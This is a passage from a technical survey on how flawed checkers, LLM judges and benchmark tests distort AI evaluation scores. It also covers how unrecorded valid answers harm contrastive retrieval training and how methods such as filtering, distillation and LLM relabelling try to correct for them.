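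The evaluator has to check calibration separately for each system's results, because testing it on a mixed sample would not reveal the cause. If the sample contained equal numbers of results from both systems, 65% would be valid, and lowering every label from 0.8 to 0.65 would leave A and B tied.

A small sample of human judgments can also correct the score. Suppose a system returns 4,000 results with an average probability of 0.55. People judge a random 200 of them without seeing the probabilities and accept 45%, while the average probability of those 200 is 0.57. The probabilities are about 0.12 too high on average for this system, so the corrected precision is 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43, or 43%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. If the human judgments are right, the estimate is correct on average, even when the probabilities are poor. Good probabilities make it more precise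 than an estimate from the human sample alone, because the errors left to correct are small.

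## Checking whether an output is valid instead of matching it to a reference

Nobody can list every valid output of a system that writes text or code. For example, one bug can have countless correct fixes. Benchmark builders can instead supply a *checker*, a procedure that accepts or rejects any output. Unit tests and language models that grade answers are both checkers. Exact comparison with a recorded answer, usually called a *reference* in work on text and code, is a very strict checker.

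A checker can fail a valid output (a *false rejection*) or pass an invalid one (a *false acceptance*). *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, rates a set of tests by the share of correct solutions that pass and the share of incorrect ones that fail. These shares are the sensitivity and specificity used earlier to correct an audit.

If a checker rejects 20% of valid outputs and accepts 5% of invalid ones, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the better system still ranks first. The order can reverse if the checker's error rates differ between systems. If it rejects 35% of the better system's valid outputs and none of the other's, the better system scores 53% and the other scores 62%.

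The common checks run roughly from strict to open:

| Check | Valid outputs it still rejects | Invalid outputs it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with one reference | Every other wording or answer | Almost none, unless the reference is wrong |
| Match with any of several references | Answers that none of the reference writers thought of | Any wrong answer among the references |
| Tests that run the output | Solutions that differ in a detail the tests happen to require | Solutions that fail only in untested cases |
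| LLM judge with a reference | Some answers that differ in substance from the reference | Plausible answers close to the reference |
| LLM judge without a reference | Answers that conflict with what the judge believes | Convincing answers with errors the judge can't detect |

The order is only approximate, because a badly written test can be as strict as an exact match.

### Matching text

Exact matching penalises some systems far more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared standard matching rules with the verdicts of an LLM judge for 36 language models on 15 tasks. The judge agreed with human raters in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. On multiple-choice questions, the matching rules scored Qwen-3 32B 24 points too low, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma-3 27B lost no points. Llama-3 70B lost 30 points on mathematics, almost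 all because the scoring program could not find the final answer in its output.

Looser matching rules create the opposite problem of accepting wrong answers. A rule that searches for the right word anywhere in an answer will also accept "not" followed by that word. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a rule-based grader that its builders tested on 32 invented wrong answers, including negations and hedged answers that named two options. The standard rules rejected only 16 of them.

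Additional references help only if they differ in substance. SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several references per question, all copied from the passage. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) give an example in which three people copied the same phrase about a round trip through Milan, and their excerpts differed only in where they began and ended. The answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but matches none of the three.

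Adding more references also helps little when a language model does the comparing. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the average accuracy of 11 LLM judges rose from 81.4% with one reference to only 82.3% with five.

### When two answers count as equivalent

Researchers who grade answers by meaning have to decide how much an answer may differ from the reference. Sekharan and colleagues tested two language models on 10,000 SQuAD questions and used a third, GPT-6 Luna, to judge the answers that failed the exact match. In one procedure, the judge received only the references and the answer, and gave full marks if the two meant the same, with nothing important added or left out. In the other, it received the question, the passage and the answer but no reference, and decided whether the passage supported the answer. An answer needed a score of at least 0.95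 out of 1 to be accepted.

| Answers that matched no reference | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 888 | 599 |
| Accepted with references only | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Accepted with question and passage only | 95.3% | 94.0% |

Most of this difference comes from partial matches. More than half of Claude's answers scored between 0.80 and 0.94 in the first procedure, meaning they overlapped substantially with the reference but had a meaningful omission or addition. With a threshold of 0.80, the judge would have accepted 91% of Claude's answers and 87% of Gemini's. Sekharan and colleagues contrast their strict definition with an older one, under which an answer may add to or improve on the reference.

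The choice of scoring method also affects the ranking. Gemini leads on exact matches (86.7 to 85.2), Claude leads when answers get credit for agreeing with a reference (92.8 to 91.7), and the two are practically tied when answers are checked against the passage.

The high acceptance rates in the second procedure may be partly due to a lenient judge. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions written to be unanswerable from the passage, and the judge accepted over 90% of the two models' answers to these. The models declined to answer about nine in ten of the unanswerable questions, so the ones they did answer may be those that were mislabelled. But no person checked the judge's verdicts, so the study can't show whether the judge or the benchmark was wrong.

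Studies that compare LLM judges with human verdicts find that the judges are worst at recognising valid answers that differ from the expected one. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, judges rejected about 5% of the answers that people had marked simply as correct, but 25% to 29% of those marked as a different valid answer. Judges also accepted wrong answers, and two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

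Even a strict judge can distort a score considerably. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The human raters accepted 72.0% of the answers, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the valid answers, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and accepted 3% of the invalid ones.

Judges do not always follow the reference they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges whether answers agreed with the reference provided. When references for a set of science questions were replaced at random, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. It often rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

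Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow instructions, but ignoring an absurd reference can be useful if the aim is to find out whether an answer is true. Ignoring the reference is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that demand unstated details

Tests run a program and check what it does, which avoids comparing wordings. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and writes a code change, or *patch*. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some of these tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that everything else still works.

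The tests usually come from the change that originally fixed the problem, so they were written to check that particular fix. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), reviewers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test required the exact wording of a warning that the problem report never mentioned. A concern from any one of three reviewers was enough to flag a task, so the figure is probably too high. OpenAI kept 500 tasks without serious flags and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

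About eighteen months later, OpenAI found that many flawed tasks had survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

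| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the task does not state | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the task does not ask for | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, illustrates the first flaw. The problem report is a request for pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes, to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string appears in the diagram as "a : String". A developer could do this by editing existing functions or by adding a new one under any name.

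The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the task description never mentions that name. If a patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, so the patch fails even if it produces correct diagrams.

The second flaw appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three reported problems with one function, but the task describes only the last. Models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

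The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and these are likely to include tasks with unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, but the overall rate could be higher because the audit did not examine the other 362.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of all 500 tasks have overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. The method flagged 23% of the tasks. On separate tasks whose status was already known, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates changes the estimate by less than one percentage point. But the known tasks were all clear cases, so the error rates could be much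 higher on borderline ones.

### Why memorising the reference solution helps

A model that saw the original fix during training may know the details that an overly narrow test requires. Suppose a test accepts only one of ten equally natural function names. A model that works from the task description passes 10% of the time, while one that remembers the fix passes every time, even if both write equally good code. If 80 of 500 tasks had such tests, the model that remembered the fixes would pass 72 more tasks on average, raising its score by about 14 percentage points.

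OpenAI found signs of this in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks over 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some original fixes. This confirms that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this affected their scores. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model can also guess a required name or infer it from similar code in the project. They suggest asking models for the required details with and without access to the code, and comparing models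 trained before and after the fix appeared.

Widening the tests or stating the required names in the description would remove this advantage on the affected tasks, but a model could still copy a remembered fix on a fair task.

### SWE-Bench Pro: strict and lenient tests together

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

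This audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Any broken tasks that the filter missed counted as sound, so both figures could be too low. But the reviewers saw only flagged tasks, which could have made them too ready to find fault.

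The auditors found overly strict tests, descriptions that omit or contradict what the tests require, and tests that accept incomplete fixes. Engineers identified low test coverage, the last of these flaws, as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others.

### Loosening and tightening the tests

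The obvious way to repair an overly strict test is to loosen it. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests for the SWE-bench Verified tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and accept both the reference fix and the patches that had passed before.

61% of the previously failed patches passed the new tests. If all of these were valid, each entry would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 entries would change rank.

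Those gains are upper limits, because loosening a test also lets wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test covered.

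Stricter tests can also reject valid patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added tests to the same benchmark to cover untested code and catch plausible but wrong patches. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. But according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 53 of the 500 tasks initially received new tests that were tied to the behaviour of the reference fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues found these tests by inspecting every task, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

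Both studies regraded patches from the leaderboard's top 30 entries. One found many correct patches that had been marked as failing, and the other found many incorrect patches that had been marked as passing. These errors partly cancel, so a total score can be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

### Agents that use tools

Checking becomes harder when an agent acts in a simulated world, for example by changing records in a shop's database. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 496 tasks from four benchmarks for such agents. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts:

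| Benchmark | How it checks | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The overall rate of 18.5% depends on how many tasks came from each benchmark, so it is weak evidence about tool-use benchmarks in general. Rates were sometimes high and sometimes low for both fixed rules and LLM judges, so neither method is clearly more reliable.

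In one τ²-Bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all the right changes and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the checker looked for the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The agent still passed because the checker expected an unchanged database.

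LLM judges can also make scores unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and the score varied from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of this variation may come from the judging, because a language model writes new grading criteria for each task on every run, but the agent's behaviour also varied. To isolate the judge's share, an evaluator would have to grade the same recorded runs repeatedly.

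Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking facts, such as whether a file exists, with fixed rules and using an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overrule a failed rule check. On their own benchmark, this method agreed with experts on 401 of 420 verdicts, and all 19 errors were false rejections. The result is encouraging, but the tasks differ from those in the audit, and the same team designed both the tasks and the checker.

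### Does a reference solution make a judge too strict?

A judge that sees the reference solution might reject valid alternatives, while one that doesn't see it might miss errors. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, compared the two on 489 coding tasks. Their judge is an agent that reads the submitted code and runs it. The table gives its error rates on patches when the benchmarks' own test scripts define what is correct:

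| | With reference solution | Without reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| False rejection | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the reference makes the judge more precise without making it rigid. The claim about precision is plausible. Without the reference, average scores for code rose by 4 points in stand-alone coding tasks and by 18 points in longer tasks where the agent also set up the software and wrote tests. The increase came almost entirely from scores based on reading the code, while scores based on running it barely changed.

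The second half does not follow, because the scripts reject valid alternatives. If a script wrongly fails a patch, a judge that also fails it counts as correct, and a judge that accepts it counts as making a false acceptance. The comparison therefore can't detect the bias it was meant to test. Elsewhere, Guan and colleagues attribute 36% of the disagreements between scripts and their judge to overly strict scripts, and 27% to overly lenient ones.

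They also had people review 93 disagreements over patches, and the reviewers sided with the judge in 94.6% of them. But the reviewers read the judge's reasoning before deciding, which may have influenced them. A better test would run both versions of the judge on patches that differ from the reference but that people had independently accepted.

### Testing the checker itself

An evaluator can measure how often a checker rejects valid outputs and accepts wrong ones by testing it on outputs already known to be valid or wrong. The valid outputs should include solutions as different from the reference as possible, since almost any checker accepts a copy of it. Aggarwal and Hu, for instance, looked for tasks that many systems had solved with clearly different patches. The wrong outputs should include near misses and an output that does nothing.

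*AfterVibe* (2026) shows why several kinds of wrong output are needed. It compares two ways of grading code on 72 tasks, one using conditions extracted for each task and the other using test commands:

| Code submitted | Passed by extracted conditions | Passed by test commands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Partly correct | 47% | 42% |
| Unchanged from before the task | 0% | 58% |
| Wrong | 1.4% | 51% |

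On partly correct code, the test commands look slightly better. They wrongly pass unchanged code because many only check something that was already true, such as whether the program compiles. The comparison includes only tasks whose correct code passed both graders, so the 100% in the first row is not a finding.

Known valid outputs are just as necessary. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), tests written by language models rejected 94% to 98% of wrong programs but accepted only 4% to 44% of correct ones. Many tests expected the wrong behaviour. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a known correct program reduced false rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less.

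With few known cases, an evaluator can estimate a checker's error rate only roughly. If a checker accepts all of 30 valid alternatives, its false rejection rate could still be as high as 10% (with no errors, the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. The evaluator should also set some cases aside for measuring error rates. Aggarwal and Hu used 40% of theirs to improve the instructions for their judges and measured the error rates on the rest.

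Wrongly rejecting valid outputs distorts scores more when the systems under test are strong, and wrongly accepting invalid ones distorts them more when the systems are weak. If a checker makes each error 10% of the time, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that is right 10% of the time scores 18%. Both errors matter more if developers also use the checker as a reward in training.

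Finally, people should check a random sample of each system's real outputs, because invented cases may not resemble real ones. In *Scientific Agents*, stricter rules caught 31 of the 32 invented wrong answers and accepted 16 of 17 correct ones, but they changed no scores on the models' actual answers. People can check such a sample more easily if judges must provide evidence, as in PROBE, where judges had to demonstrate each bug.

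## Training when unrecorded answers are treated as wrong

Developers often train systems on labels with the same kinds of gaps as a benchmark's test labels. While missing answers in test labels distort only the score, a system trained on incomplete labels learns to avoid valid answers that nobody recorded.

### How training pushes valid answers away

Many search models turn each query and each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and rank passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Developers usually train these models with a *contrastive loss*, which compares one recorded answer with *m* passages that count as wrong, called *negatives*:

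loss = −log [ e<sup>s₀</sup> / (e<sup>s₀</sup> + e<sup>s₁</sup> + … + e<sup>sₘ</sup>) ]

Here *s*₀ is the similarity between the query and the recorded answer, and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the similarities of the negatives. The fraction is the recorded answer's share of the total. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes each negative's similarity down with a strength equal to that negative's share *p* of the total, and pushes the recorded answer's similarity up with a strength of 1 minus its own share.

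Suppose that one of three negatives is really a missing positive, and that the model has rightly given it the same similarity as the recorded answer:

| Passage | Similarity | Share of the total | Push on its similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer | 4 | 47.6% | Up, 0.524 |
| Missing positive | 4 | 47.6% | Down, 0.476 |
| Wrong passage | 1 | 2.4% | Down, 0.024 |
| Another wrong passage | 1 | 2.4% | Down, 0.024 |

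Training pushes the unrecorded valid passage away 20 times as strongly as either wrong one. If the two valid passages were word-for-word copies, the upward and downward pushes would nearly cancel, because the model has to give identical texts the same similarity. The two usually differ, though, so the model can reduce its loss by learning whatever happens to distinguish recorded answers from unrecorded ones.

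Randomly chosen negatives rarely cause this problem. If a query has 100 valid passages among MS MARCO's 8.8 million, a random passage is valid about once in 88,000 draws. But random passages are easy to reject, so the model soon learns little from them. Developers therefore add *hard negatives*, wrong passages that closely resemble right ones, and usually take them from the top results of an existing search model. A good search model also ranks valid passages near the top, so some of the passages chosen as negatives are missing positives.

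*Hardest negative* mining, which keeps only the most similar negative, is especially prone to treating a valid answer as wrong. *Learning video retrieval models with relevance-aware online mining* (2022) gives the example of a video with the recorded caption "take bottle". If the other captions are "pick up bottle of wine" and "close the fridge", the method will use the one about the wine bottle as the negative, even though it also describes the video.

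### RocketQA: most of the top "negatives" were relevant

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 MS MARCO questions and found that about 70% were "actually positives or highly relevant". For a question about the name of a test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the top unlabelled passage gave the same answer as the recorded passage, the Thompson test.

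To filter the negatives, they trained a *cross-encoder*, a slower model that reads the question and the passage together. They kept a top-ranked passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder gave it a score below 0.1 out of 1. The table shows the effect on MRR@10, which is higher the closer the first recorded answer is to the top:

| Training method | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Recorded answers to other questions as negatives | 32.4% |
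| Same, with more of them per question | 33.3% |
| Unfiltered hard negatives added | 26.0% |
| Filtered hard negatives added | 36.4% |
| Filtered hard negatives and 1.7 million extra questions, labelled by the cross-encoder | 37.0% |

The model performed much worse with unfiltered hard negatives than with none, but better with filtered ones than with none. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to missing positives, which is plausible given the 70% figure. But the filter also made the negatives easier, which may explain some of the improvement. For the Achilles question, it replaced the top-ranked passage with the ninth-ranked one, which was about tendon length in children.

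### Filtering by similarity score

Running a cross-encoder on millions of passages takes a lot of compute, so many developers filter by a simple score instead. *NV-Embed* (2024) describes a common rule, taken from an earlier system, NV-Retriever. A search model scores the recorded answer and every candidate, and developers drop any candidate whose score is more than 95% of the recorded answer's. If the recorded answer scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) applies the same rule to images of document pages.

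The rule assumes that valid passages score nearly as high as the recorded one and that wrong passages score lower. If the recorded passage scores 0.95 because it repeats the query's wording, a valid passage in different words may score only 0.85 and remain a negative. The limit also depends on the scoring model's scale. A model whose scores were all 1 higher would rank passages identically, but the limit would rise from 0.76 to 1.71. That is equivalent to 0.71 on the original scale, so the rule would drop more passages.

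A better scoring method helps somewhat. *Reason to Contrast* (2026) chose negatives with a method called ECRR instead of an embedding model. According to an LLM judge, this left fewer missing positives on six datasets. The resulting system's average score rose from 74.0% to 74.7%. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites work in which having a language model judge each candidate removed missing positives more effectively than using a score threshold.

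### Soft targets from a stronger model

Developers can also keep doubtful negatives and train the search model to reproduce the judgements of a stronger model, called the teacher. This technique is known as *distillation*. The teacher gives each passage a target share, and the push on a passage becomes the difference between its current share and its target. In the example above, a teacher that divides the total equally between the two valid passages gives each a target of 50%. The missing positive then gets an upward push of 0.024 instead of a downward push of 0.476.

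*Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) reports an MRR@10 of 36.5% on MS MARCO for a version of RocketQA that uses soft targets and trains the two models together. That is about the same as RocketQA's score with filtered negatives.

Distillation relies on the teacher model to recognise valid answers that the labels omit. But teachers usually train on the same incomplete labels, so they may have learned to reject some of those answers.

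### Losses for positive and unlabelled data

A *positive-unlabelled loss* corrects for missing positives on average, without identifying any of them. Suppose that a share π of all items is valid, and let the *penalty* of an item be the loss that it would cause if it counted as wrong. The average penalty over all items is then a mixture:

average over all items = π × average over valid items + (1 − π) × average over invalid items

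Only the last term should affect training. If the recorded answers are a random sample of the valid ones, their average penalty is an estimate of the average over all valid items, so

contribution of invalid items = average over all items − π × average over recorded answers

For example, suppose the average penalty is 0.25 over all items and 2.0 over recorded answers, and a tenth of the items are valid (π = 0.1). The invalid items then contribute 0.25 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.05, and the valid items contribute the remaining four-fifths of the penalty. The full loss adds a term, also weighted by π, that rewards the model for accepting the recorded answers.

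A flexible model can give the recorded answers such high scores that the subtracted term in this formula makes the estimate negative, which is impossible for a real penalty. A common fix is to set negative estimates to zero.

The formula also needs the right value of π, which depends on where the negatives come from. In document search, π might be 0.00001 for random passages and 0.7 for the top-ranked passages that Qu and colleagues examined. As with the Elkan–Noto conversion, the correction is wrong if annotators recorded mainly the easy answers.

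### Embeddings that represent uncertainty

Image-search researchers have also changed the embeddings themselves. PCME, a model that Chun and others published in 2021, represents each photograph and caption as a normal distribution over possible points instead of a single point. The closer the two distributions are, the higher the estimated probability that the caption and photograph match. Chun and others later used PCME as one of the five models that supplied candidates for ECCV Caption.

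Its successor, PCME++, measures closeness by the expected squared distance between a random point in each cloud:

expected squared distance = squared distance between the centres + total variance of both clouds

A caption like the one about the tennis player fits many photographs, but only one is labelled as a match. With single points, training pulls the caption towards that photograph and pushes it away from others that look almost the same. With clouds, training can instead increase the caption's variance, which gives all these photographs a moderate match probability. But a caption's variance adds the same amount to its distance from every photograph, so it can't change their order. Any improvement in ranking has to come from better centres or the photographs' variances.

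The method assumes that a model can estimate from a caption how many photographs the caption is likely to fit. PCME++ also treats an unrecorded pair as a match, with a lower weight, if its clouds are at least as close as those of the recorded pair. This recovers missing positives only if the model already ranks them well. PCME's high rank on ECCV Caption is weak evidence for the approach, because pool bias may explain it.

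### RLHN: relabelling the training data

Developers can also correct the labels before training. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* with a method called RLHN. They started from a public training collection of 1.6 million examples, each with a query, its recorded passages and a set of hard negatives. They dropped 8 of its 15 datasets, which slightly improved their search model, and then relabelled the remaining 680,000 examples in two stages. The language model GPT-4o-mini compared up to 25 negatives per query with the recorded passage. If it found any of them relevant, the more expensive GPT-4o judged the example again.

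The table shows the share of examples with at least one missing positive among the negatives:

| Dataset | Examples | Share flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Share confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 5,500 | 66% | 33% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two passages) | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |
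| SciDocsRR (scientific papers) | 12,655 | 16% | 3% |

Thakur and colleagues write that up to 56% of MS MARCO's examples are affected, but the counts in their table (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%. They do not explain the difference. They discarded examples with more than seven missing positives, but these were less than 1% of the affected examples, too few to account for it. The higher figure is probably right, because it agrees with their statement that MS MARCO supplies 91.6% of all affected examples.

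Neither figure is comparable with RocketQA's 70%, which is a share of passages, not of examples. Across all datasets, 58% of the affected examples had one missing positive and 19% had two. If that holds for MS MARCO, only about 4% to 7% of its negatives were valid. This is probably so far below 70% because Qu and colleagues read only top-ranked passages and counted "highly relevant" ones, whereas GPT-4o was instructed to accept a passage only if it contained everything necessary in the recorded answer.

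### Removing or relabelling

Thakur and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o's verdicts. They removed every affected example, removed only the missing positives from the list of negatives, or moved the missing positives to the list of right answers. They then trained E5, a search model with 110 million parameters, on all three versions, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion, on the last two. The tests were 16 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from many fields, and five from AIR-Bench, whose queries and labels come from language models. Seven of the BEIR datasets were unlike anything in the training data. Scores are nDCG@10:

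| Model and training data | BEIR, all 16 | BEIR, 7 unseen | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, original labels | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.368 |
| E5, affected examples removed | 0.506 | 0.423 | 0.364 |
| E5, missing positives removed | 0.511 | 0.431 | 0.374 |
| E5, missing positives relabelled | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.386 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original labels | 0.504 | 0.441 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, missing positives removed | 0.502 | 0.433 | 0.348 |
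| Qwen2.5-7B, missing positives relabelled | 0.518 | 0.454 | 0.365 |

Relabelling worked best for both models. Removing the affected examples discarded about half of the training data but made E5 only slightly worse, so those examples had contributed little.

Removing valid answers from the negatives helped E5 a little and did not help Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from adding those answers as positives. Treating valid answers as negatives did much less harm here than in RocketQA, perhaps because far fewer of these negatives were valid.

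The gains were uneven. E5 improved from 0.442 to 0.497 on Robust04, a news collection with many judged documents per query, but fell from 0.391 to 0.367 on Climate-FEVER, a climate fact-checking dataset. Re-rankers also improved, from 0.575 to 0.583 on BEIR. This supports the concern about distillation, since re-rankers trained on incomplete labels commonly serve as teachers.

On 670 query-passage pairs, GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors was only 0.39 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32. For the question "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?", GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. Relabelling can evidently help despite such errors, but LLM judges tend to accept too much, which adds wrong answers to the training data.

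Thakur and colleagues also tested whether re-rankers could find the same missing positives without a large language model. If GPT-4o had found three among a query's negatives, for example, they checked how many of those three were in a re-ranker's top three. The best of six re-rankers found 88% on SciDocsRR and 78% on FEVER, but only 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA. On the last two datasets, a filter based on re-ranker scores would either leave many missing positives among the negatives or discard many good negatives.

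### ARHN: relabelling with an open model

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, relabelled the same seven datasets with Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. It first copies the part of each passage that answers the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these excerpts by how well they answer the query, and the new label depends on the recorded passage's place in the ranking:

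- A negative whose excerpt ranks above the recorded passage's becomes a right answer.
- A negative with an excerpt that ranks lower leaves the training data.
- A negative without an excerpt stays a negative.

The middle rule covers borderline cases. For the query "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the recorded passage gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 and two negatives give 10 to 21. The method drops those negatives regardless of which range is right.

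| Training data | E5, 16 BEIR datasets | E5, 7 unseen | LG-ANNA (7 billion parameters), 16 BEIR datasets | LG-ANNA, 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.508 | 0.425 | 0.546 | 0.464 |
| 95% filter | 0.511 | 0.431 | | |
| RLHN | 0.515 | 0.445 | | |
| ARHN, borderline negatives removed | 0.510 | 0.427 | 0.547 | 0.465 |
| ARHN, relabelling only | 0.511 | 0.432 | 0.551 | 0.470 |
| ARHN, both | 0.521 | 0.446 | 0.554 | 0.475 |

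Choi and colleagues' conclusion that relabelling and removal reinforce each other is doubtful. It rests on the results for E5, where the combined gain (0.013) is much larger than the sum of the separate gains (0.005). But their relabelling-only scores for E5 are identical, on all 16 datasets, to scores that Thakur and colleagues had published for a different method, the removal of missing positives found by GPT-4o-mini alone. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to the third decimal place 16 times, so the relabelling-only scores may have been copied by mistake. With LG-ANNA, the combined gain (0.008) is only slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains (0.006).

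Relabelling with a weaker model can make results worse. When Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead of the larger Qwen3-32B, E5's score fell to 0.501, lower than with the original labels. Qwen3-8B relabelled an average of 3.1 of the ten negatives per query as correct, compared with 1.6 for Qwen3-32B, and probably accepted many wrong answers. Developers should therefore check a sample of the new labels by hand before training on them.

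### What one valid answer per input can teach

In *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) asked what any training method could, in principle, learn from incomplete labels. In their model, every input has a set of valid answers, and the training data show only one of them, picked at random. A *hypothesis* is a rule that assigns a set of answers to every input. The learner is given a list of hypotheses and must use it to find a good one.

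A hypothesis's recall is easy to estimate because it equals, on average, the share of training answers that fall within its sets. Precision is hard to estimate because the data contain no wrong answers. Machine learning methods usually choose the hypothesis that best fits the data, but here the rule "every answer is valid" fits any data perfectly, with 100% recall, even though its precision is close to zero.

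Even with only two hypotheses, it can be impossible to tell from the training data which is more precise. Suppose that each input has a million valid answers. One hypothesis returns a single valid answer per input, for a precision of 100%, and the other returns a single wrong answer, for a precision of 0%. With 1,000 training examples, there is a 99.9% chance that the first hypothesis's answer never appears. The second hypothesis's answer never appears either, so the data almost certainly look the same for both.

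A hypothesis's precision can't be calculated from the training answers alone, because nobody knows how many valid answers an input has. Suppose an input has 8 valid answers and a hypothesis returns 4 answers, 3 of them valid. A training answer chosen at random from the 8 has a 3/8 chance of being among those 4. Multiplying 3/8 by 8/4, the number of valid answers divided by the number returned, gives the correct precision of 75%, but this requires knowing that there are 8 valid answers.

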